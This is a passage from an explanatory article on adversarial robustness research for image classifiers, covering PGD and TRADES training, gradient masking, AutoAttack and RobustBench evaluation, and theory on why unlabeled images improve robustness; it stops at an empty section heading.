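# Adversarial training with unlabeled and generated data at DeepMind, 2019 to 2021

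## Adversarial training and the problem it left open in 2018

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to each image that make the model misclassify it, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Between 2019 and 2021, a group at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, raised the method's scores on its usual benchmark, largely by training on more images. The group started from the puzzle of why the best-known model trained this way withstood nearly every attack on its training images but fewer than half of the attacks on new ones.

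An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) showed a photograph of a sloth beside a near-identical altered copy. A classifier labeled the original a sloth and the copy a race car, each with more than 99% confidence. No pixel differed by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

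Most of the work described here uses CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers.

Before measuring robustness, researchers have to define the threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used the two common ones in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The ℓ∞ threat model lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image, but none by more than ε = 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 threat model limits the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole image to 128/255. An attacker could reach that limit by changing a single value by about half its range,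 or every value by about 2.3/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how changes this small can matter. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose every weight has size 0.01. To make a cat pass for a dog, the attacker lowers each value by 8/255 where the weight is positive and raises it by 8/255 where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A cat that scored 0.46 before the attack would score −0.5 after it and be classified as a dog.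 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02, so a classifier can be barely affected by random noise and still fail badly against a chosen change that is no larger.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep neural networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They turned the idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

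η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which grows as the model's prediction for image x gets further from the correct label y, and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss would rise with each pixel value. The attack keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε. One network tested misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

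By 2016 this was the generally accepted explanation, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), but it seems to be incomplete. Many networks are made of very many linear pieces, and if the explanation were right, an image and its attacked copy should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still explains why inputs with many dimensions are so vulnerable to attack. But if the gradient changes along the way, an attack that takes several small steps should work better than one that takes a single big step.

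### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change could produce:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the threat model, δ is a change from it, L is the loss, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. This formulation covers every attack within the threat model, including ones that nobody has invented yet, because if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change fools the model. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a search has to approximate it, and the guarantee is only as reliable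 as that search.

Mądry and colleagues searched for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated version of FGSM. One training step on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 runs as follows.

1. Random start. The algorithm adds to each of the 3,072 values a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Signed gradient step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves each value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
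3. Projection. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, it cuts the change back to 8/255. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat, seven times in all.
4. Parameter update. It computes the loss on the attacked image with the correct label, treats the change δ as fixed, and adjusts the parameters θ a little to lower that loss.

If the change to a single pixel value starts at +3/255 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, the change goes to 5/255, then 7/255, then 9/255, which the projection cuts to 8/255. In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇L)), with α = 2/255. For ℓ2 attacks, the usual variant divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The next time the same image comes up, the parameters have changed, so the search begins again from a new random start.

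Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs its own gradient, and the number of steps can't be reduced much. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps. They warned that using fewer than seven often produces models that merely mask their gradients from the attack, and they found no significant gain from using more than ten.

The procedure might not have worked, because the search could have stopped at poor solutions, with losses far below the true worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, though it can't exclude rare points with higher loss that gradients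 don't lead to.

The other doubt was about step 4, because lowering the loss at one attacked image might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem implies that it does if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

Two findings from those experiments shaped later practice. First, training against one-step FGSM at this ε failed because the network overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, and PGD still fooled it. Second, small networks trained against PGD could collapse into giving the same answer for every image, whereas wider ones learned to classify.

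Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. They called this "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

### TRADES

Part of the shortfall comes from a conflict between the two accuracies. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made it explicit by splitting the robust error, the share of images that the model gets wrong under the best possible attack, into two parts:

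robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error counts the images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error counts the images that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across it.

In a toy example, a line consists of strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that has learned every strip makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push a point into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50% even though it is no better than guessing. Real photographs of cats and trucks are presumably not arranged like this, so the example proves only that reducing natural error and reducing robust error can conflict.

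Their training loss, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. In the notation that Gowal and colleagues use:

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the ten classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This term is large when some allowed change to the image shifts the prediction, and minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

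Mądry's loss penalizes the network for failing to predict the correct label on the attacked image. The second TRADES term penalizes only a change in the prediction between the clean and attacked images, whether or not the prediction is right. A network that always gave the same answer would reduce this term to zero, so TRADES also needs the first term. Because the second term doesn't use labels, it can be computed on unlabeled images, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. At the clean image, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the search for an attacked image has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

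Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, β = 0.1 gave 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy, while β = 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% against twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's model on the same test. Its robust accuracy was still 28 points below its clean accuracy.

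### A failure to generalize

The more puzzling gap was between training images and test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, tracked both during adversarial training. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the two stayed close and the model reached around 90% robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-10 a wide network fully fitted the training images even under attack, yet managed only 47% on attacked test images. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, described Mądry's model in the same terms, with near 100% robust accuracy on the training set and 46% on the test set. (The figures of 46% and 47% come from slightly different evaluations.)

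Mądry's model had a low loss on attacked training images, so the optimization had worked and the network was big enough to resist attacks around 50,000 images. Its classification also generalized to new photographs, with a clean test accuracy of about 87%, but its robustness did not. Under twenty-step PGD, the model had a robust error of 54.2%, which in the terms of TRADES consisted of 12.7 points of natural error and 41.5 points of boundary error. More than three quarters of the failures were therefore images that the model classified correctly until they were attacked.

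The finding also weakens the argument that larger networks would help by fitting attacked training images better, because this network already fitted nearly all of them. Larger networks might still generalize better for other reasons. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the problem was too little data, and the DeepMind group pursued that idea.

### Why a DeepMind group took up the problem

In March 2019 the group, which called itself Robust and Verified Deep Learning, consisted of Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. Image classification was never its main concern. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) began from situations in which even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. A model with a low average loss can still do arbitrarily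 badly on a particular input, and nobody can search all possible inputs for the worst. They therefore proposed a workable proxy, the worst loss within a small distance of each known input, averaged over those inputs. Mądry's objective minimizes this quantity. The proxy is a lower bound on the true worst case, so a low value cannot rule out catastrophic failures on other inputs. Adversarial training was among the few defenses that held up in their tests, which helps explain why the group kept working on it.

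In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (December 2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues applied the same thinking to systems that act. They imagined a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Ordinary testing would need at least that many miles to show that the car was worth deploying. In their experiments, a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A search aimed at likely failures found a fall with about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. They suggested using such failures in training, among other uses, and cited Mądry's work as the precedent.

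The group's March 2019 statement set out three aims: to test whether systems meet a specification, to train them to meet it, and to prove formally that they do. Others at DeepMind had already counted robustness as a safety problem. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) divided safety problems into robustness and specification, and listed robustness to adversaries among the robustness problems.

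In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Kohli described his team and the one working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could in principle take on any task, as "sister teams" that shared techniques. His team worked on problems already present in machine learning, while the other worked on problems expected some years later. Kohli also thought robustness was inseparable from the old question of whether a system generalizes beyond the examples it was trained on, which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had failed to do.

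Kohli and colleagues called small pixel changes an "excellent testbed" for that question and wanted to move on to properties that matter more directly in the real world. They hoped to find out how much a method that withstands pixel changes of up to 8/255 would help keep a robot from falling or a car from crashing, which could not be determined from CIFAR-10 scores.

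## How robust accuracy is measured

Every robust accuracy quoted so far depends on the attack used to measure it, because nobody can check every allowed change to an image. An exact check is computationally intractable in general, even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the field's main public ranking.

A reported robust accuracy is an upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that image. If one attack makes a model misclassify 4,000 of the 10,000 test images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a second attack succeeds on 300 of the remaining 6,000, the bound drops to 57%, and no later attack can raise it. Some methods prove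 lower bounds instead, but these are often far too low, so the ranking doesn't use them.

The upper bound can be very loose. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing.

### Gradient masking

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples. In gradient masking, this gradient is missing, too small or too noisy to be useful, so the attack fails and the model looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist near the input. Masking can be deliberate or arise by accident during training.

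In their 2018 paper on weak attacks, Uesato and colleagues called the resulting error a model's "obscurity" to an attack, which they defined as the model's true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack produces. A high score can come from few adversarial examples or from high obscurity, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

They used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, to tell the two apart. It adds a random pattern of tiny changes to one copy of the image, subtracts the same pattern from another, and compares the model's scores on the two copies. The difference shows roughly how the scores change along that pattern, and averaging over many patterns gives a substitute for the gradient.

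Several well-regarded defenses collapsed under better attacks:

- PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image toward more typical images before classifying it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to about 10% under SPSA.
- A defense that randomly resizes and pads each image fell from 36% to about 1% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with changes of at most 2/255. The attack followed the gradient averaged over the random choices.
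- A denoising network placed in front of a classifier had won a 2017 competition for defenses. It fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet under ordinary PGD. The earlier test had used adversarial images computed for the classifier without its denoiser, whereas Uesato and colleagues attacked the two as a single network.

By contrast, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence against severe gradient masking in that model, but it doesn't show that PGD finds every adversarial example.

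### One attack for each wrong class

The next improvement came from changing what the attack tries to maximize. A classifier gives each class a score z, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The margin loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score:

margin = max over t ≠ y of (z_t − z_y)

The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. PGD on this loss targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not be a class it can push above the correct one.

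Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, gave a small example of how PGD can miss a successful attack. The image is a single number, which the attacker can raise or lower by up to ε. Raising it increases the score of wrong class 1, but never above that of the correct class. Lowering it enough makes wrong class 2 overtake the correct class. A PGD run that starts on the upper side keeps raising the number, so it never reaches class 2. Half of all random starts are on that side, so at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²).

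Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately on z_t − z_y for each wrong class t. In the example, it always succeeds with one run per wrong class. They proved that the same holds for any number of classes if the model is linear across the whole set of allowed changes and that set is convex, as the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets are. Real networks aren't linear, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear around each image, which is probably why the attack works so well on them.

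With 180,000 gradient steps per image for each attack, well-tuned PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. The attacks reduced the TRADES model's accuracy to 53.70% and 53.07%, respectively. On MNIST, where the robust network was much less linear, PGD was slightly more effective than MultiTargeted.

The choice of attack mattered far more for the best model that the group trained with unlabeled web images in 2019. Uesato and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 63.65% for it under 20-step FGSM, a form of PGD that takes little compute and was then the usual basis for comparison. Its accuracy fell to 61.10% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, and to 56.30% under MultiTargeted with 200 steps and 20 restarts for each class. The model's lead over TRADES also shrank, from 6.5 points under FGSM to 3.7 under MultiTargeted, so a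 weak attack can overstate both a model's robust accuracy and its improvement over another model.

SPSA had not revealed the problem, since this model's accuracy under it was 64.9%. SPSA does not need the model's gradient, but in this test it still optimized the ordinary margin, so it could presumably get stuck on the wrong class just as PGD does.

### AutoAttack

Researchers using MultiTargeted still had to choose step sizes and restarts, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a test with nothing to tune in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that most attacks maximize.

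Attacks that use cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient shrinks toward zero, and the computer's limited precision can round it to exactly zero. A model can reach this state without becoming more robust. For example, multiplying all its scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but pushes the probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. One published model had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy, but 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

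AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, with 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
2. APGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes. In its basic form this loss is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 1,000 still gives −0.4, so overconfidence can't flatten it.
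3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, again with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses only its scores.

CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so the DLR attack covers all of them, much as MultiTargeted does. On the group's 2019 model, the DLR attack alone lowered accuracy to 56.27%, close to the 56.03% reached by all four attacks together. APGD on cross-entropy alone lowered it only to 60.17%.

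Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models that involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. For most models trained with Mądry's method or TRADES, accuracy dropped by only a few points. The 2019 DeepMind model's accuracy dropped by only 0.27 points, because the group had already tested it with the MultiTargeted attack. The one model whose accuracy didn't drop also came from DeepMind, whose researchers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses.

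### AA+MT and two misleading scores

For their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues combined parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted in a sequence known as AA+MT:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
2. APGD on the DLR loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
3. MultiTargeted, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The AA+MT sequence omits FAB and Square Attack, but on CIFAR-10 this makes almost no difference. The study's best model scored 65.88% under AutoAttack and 65.87% under AA+MT, a negligible gap given that ten CIFAR-10 training runs with identical settings varied by about a quarter of a point. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, AutoAttack was the stronger test, with accuracy of 36.88% compared with 37.70% under AA+MT.

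Weak and strong tests can rank models differently. The group used MART, a variant of adversarial training whose loss treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones, to train a WRN-70-16 with extra unlabeled images. This model is a Wide ResNet image classifier with 70 layers and a width multiplier of 16. It scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD, which would have beaten the study's best result by more than five points. Under the stronger attacks it scored 60.63%, more than five points below that result. Gowal and colleagues attributed the difference to moderate gradient masking.

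In the other case, two WRN-28-10 models were trained on the same data with the same method, except that the training attack maximized cross-entropy for one and the margin loss for the other. Under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss, their robust accuracy was almost equal, at 61.46% for the cross-entropy model and 61.53% for the margin model. Under AA+MT, the cross-entropy model fell 3.05 points to 58.41% and the margin model fell 6.35 points to 55.18%. The weaker PGD test overestimated the margin model's robustness more, perhaps because that model had trained against almost the same attack.

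This may also explain part of the 2019 model's large drop, since its training attack used the margin loss too. In the 2019 paper, the accuracy of Mądry's original model fell 2.5 points between 20-step FGSM and MultiTargeted, while that of the group's own version of Mądry's method, trained with the margin loss, fell 5.8. The two models also differed in depth and training schedule, so the comparison is only suggestive.

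Masking can affect which model researchers choose as well as how they score it. The 2020 study used 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images to decide which version of each model to keep, and ran the compute-intensive test only at the end. This process could select a version whose adversarial examples exist but are hard for PGD to find. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommended using strong attacks for selection as well.

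### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench made AutoAttack a common standard. Its maintainers run the attack themselves on submitted models and publish a ranking for each dataset and threat model. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

The ranking excludes three kinds of defense that tend to defeat standard attacks without removing many adversarial examples:

- Models whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels.
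- Models that make random choices when classifying. Their answers can vary from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that solve an optimization problem for every image they classify, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness and that the exclusions may bias the ranking. They preferred a narrower ranking with reliable scores and said they would relax the rules once a dependable standard test existed for the excluded models.

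Each entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers may keep private. They can list a model temporarily without a copy, but mark its score as unverified.

The table has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy from any known attack, so outside researchers can correct a score. AutoAttack also raises a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because a random search shouldn't beat attacks that have full access to the model. The maintainers added the warning after testing a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%.

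Another column marks models trained with extra data, which clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. The mark applies to the unlabeled web images that the DeepMind group used but not to generated images, presumably because a generator trained only on the benchmark's training set adds no new photographs. A 2021 DeepMind entry trained with a million synthetic images is listed as using no extra data, with a footnote about the images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues question whether this is a fair comparison, because large synthetic training sets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

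*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticizes it for listing only robust models. Without ordinary classifiers in the same table, readers can't see how much a defense lowers clean accuracy.

### Has AutoAttack become too weak?

Researchers have since found ways to improve on AutoAttack's hand-picked set of four attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces it with an automatic search for a good combination. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable on every model, and that switching from cross-entropy to another loss partway through a PGD run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average. This is a stronger criticism of attacks that use a single loss than of AutoAttack,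 which already uses several, though in separate runs.

For ordinary adversarially trained models, the known corrections to reported robust accuracy are tiny. The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table scores 42.67% under AutoAttack, and a 2024 attack called MALT lowered it only to 42.66%. The true figure could still be lower, since all the attacks could miss the same adversarial examples. But the attacks differ enough, with Square Attack using no gradients, that a large error seems unlikely for these models.

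AutoAttack scores are less reliable for such models with added components. When the developers of MeanSparse inserted their operation into that same network after training, its AutoAttack score rose to 44.78%. An attack adapted to the operation lowered the score to 42.25%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse, but the table has no warning that AutoAttack might be unreliable for this model. As of 2026, RobustBench still scores models with AutoAttack and excludes defenses that use randomness or optimization when classifying. Huang, Chen and Lin note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that its competitive entries still rely on adversarial training.

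## Training for robustness without labels

Photographs are easy to collect from the web, but labeling them takes paid human work. If robustness needs more data, as Schmidt and colleagues suspected, it matters a lot whether the additional images need labels. In 2019 the DeepMind group argued that most of them don't. It supported this claim with a theorem about an artificial problem and with experiments in which it hid most of the labels in ordinary datasets.

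### Why robustness needs more images

The artificial problem comes from Schmidt and colleagues, who made it simple enough to solve exactly. An "image" is a list of d numbers, and it belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. A fixed vector θ*, which the learner doesn't know, is the average image of class +1, and −θ* is the average image of class −1. Each image is its class average plus noise:

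x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here g is a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. σ can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single value then carries almost no information about the class, but all d values together are enough to determine it.

A linear classifier with weights w outputs the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of x. The output is correct when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. Across images, y⟨w, x⟩ follows a normal distribution with mean ⟨w, θ*⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. The clean error is therefore Φ(−⟨w, θ*⟩ / (σ‖w‖₂)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

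As in the cat-and-dog example, the best ℓ∞ attack moves every value by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers y⟨w, x⟩ by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. The attack shifts the mean of the distribution and leaves its spread alone, so

robust error = Φ(−(⟨w, θ*⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂))

Unlike the robust accuracy of a neural network, this figure is exact.

To learn w, multiply each training image by its label and average the results. The average of n images equals θ* plus leftover noise of size σ/√n in each entry. Take a million values, as in a one-megapixel grayscale image, with every entry of θ* equal to +1 or −1, σ = 16 and ε = 0.25. The formula gives these typical results:

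| Labeled images | ⟨w, θ*⟩ | ε‖w‖₁ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 3.2 million | 0.005% | almost 100% |
| 9 | 1.0 million | 1.08 million | almost 0 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.0 million | 0.82 million | almost 0 | 0.4% |
| θ* known exactly | 1.0 million | 0.25 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Training on one image is enough for a classifier to reach nearly perfect accuracy on clean images, but not to make it robust. On a clean image, the noise left in the classifier's weights w is multiplied by unrelated noise in the image, and the products mostly cancel. An attacker's changes don't cancel, because the attacker knows w and shifts each value against the sign of its weight. Every error in w, in either direction, increases ‖w‖₁, which lets the attacker change the classifier's output more.

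The same reasoning gives the number of training images needed for robustness. While noise dominates w, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8 · d · σ/√n. The attack's effect, ε‖w‖₁, exceeds the signal, which is about d, unless n is more than roughly 0.64 · ε²σ². Since σ² can be as large as a constant times √d, the number of images needed grows as ε²√d. For the same ε, if each image has 100 times as many values, robustness requires 10 times as many training images, while clean accuracy still requires only one.

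The formal theorem assumes less noise and has looser constants. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, then 64ε²√d labeled images reduce the robust error to 1% or less with high probability. If ε is smaller, one labeled image is enough to reach the same error.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d training images, every learning method has an average robust error of almost 50%, however much computation it uses and whether or not its classifier is linear. A classifier that always answers "+1" does about as well.

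Their proof treats θ* as a random draw. After n images, the learner's best estimate of θ* is μ, a shrunken version of the images' average. New images of class +1 scatter around μ, and new images of class −1 scatter around −μ in a cloud of the same shape. If no entry of μ is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract μ from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Both clouds then center on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart, and the attacker doesn't need to know which classifier is used. With few images, the entries of μ have a typical size of √n/σ, and the largest of d entries is about √(2 log d) times bigger. Keeping the largest below ε requires n < ε²σ² / (2 log d), which is where the logarithm comes from.

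Schmidt and colleagues also studied a variant in which robustness need not require more data. It resembles the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, with every value either +1 or −1 and matching the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more images for robustness than for clean accuracy. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single image is then enough for both. In real networks, a thresholding layer based on this idea greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

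Photographs may also be easier than the Gaussian problem. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that real images could have less noise and that a network's design could build in knowledge about images that the theorem's learner lacks. Their most direct evidence from photographs came from Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of more than 600,000 digits photographed on buildings. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did.

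### One label and many guesses

Uesato and colleagues kept the Gaussian problem and took away all the labels but one. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Multiply the one labeled image by its label and use the result as the weights of a first classifier.
2. Let this classifier guess a label for each of m unlabeled images, multiply each image by its guess, and average the results to get the final weights.

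The guesses are pseudo-labels, which an already trained classifier assigns to unlabeled images. Under the same assumptions about θ*, σ and ε as before, the theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, once m reaches 256ε²√d. That is four times the number in the theorem for labeled images, but this theorem requires one label instead of thousands.

In the megapixel example, the first classifier mislabels about one image in 20,000, so it would almost certainly label all 16 images correctly if they were unlabeled. The final weights and the robust error of 0.4% would then be the same as with 16 labeled images.

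The general proof has to allow for some wrong pseudo-labels. The final weights w equal γθ* plus averaged noise, where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. It is then enough to show that ⟨w, θ*⟩ is large and ‖w‖₂ is not too large. Since ‖w‖₁ is at most √d · ‖w‖₂, a bound on the robust error follows from its formula.

A pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own image. Noise that points along the first classifier's weights influences the pseudo-label, so the noise terms no longer average out like independent draws. Uesato and colleagues handled this by bounding the length of w for all 2^m possible sets of pseudo-labels at once and assuming that every noise term lowers ⟨w, θ*⟩. These worst-case bounds make the constant larger but don't change the growth with d.

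Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently proved a parallel theorem with a neater argument in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They rotated the coordinates so that the first axis lies along the first classifier's weights. A pseudo-label then depends only on the noise along that axis, and the noise along the other d − 1 axes averages out as usual. Their first classifier needs to be right only two thirds of the time, whereas the DeepMind proof uses one that is right 99% of the time. This weaker requirement makes the constant larger, and their bound on the number of unlabeled images is 72 times their bound on the number of labeled ones.

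Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal, multiplying it by γ, but don't change its direction, so more images can compensate. Because the noise shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of images, the learner needs 1/γ² times as many. If 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, γ is 0.6 and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many images. If half are wrong, γ is zero and adding images doesn't help.

The DeepMind theorem is weakest for very small ε, where it requires only 100 unlabeled images. Its bound on the probability of failure includes the term 0.996^m, where m is the number of unlabeled images. This term is 67% at m = 100 and drops below 1% only at about 1,150 images. This is probably because the bound is loose, not because more data is needed.

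A bigger limitation is that the problem makes clean classification easy. The images form two symmetric clusters and vary most along the line through the cluster centers, so unlabeled images alone reveal that line. A single label then nearly solves the task by showing which cluster belongs to which class. Runtian Zhai and colleagues used this in a third proof from 2019. According to Carmon and colleagues, the method in that proof finds the line with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. Photographs of cats and trucks don't fall into two round clusters, so the theorem mainly makes it plausible that unlabeled images could be enough.

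Zhai's group also trained networks on CIFAR-10, treating the current model's predictions as true labels at every step. In a fourth concurrent paper, Amir Najafi and colleagues replaced the single predicted label with soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes and depend on the adversarial loss. Carmon and colleagues note that both groups hid some of a dataset's labels but added no new images to CIFAR-10, and that neither beat the best robust accuracy of the time.

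### When extra images do harm

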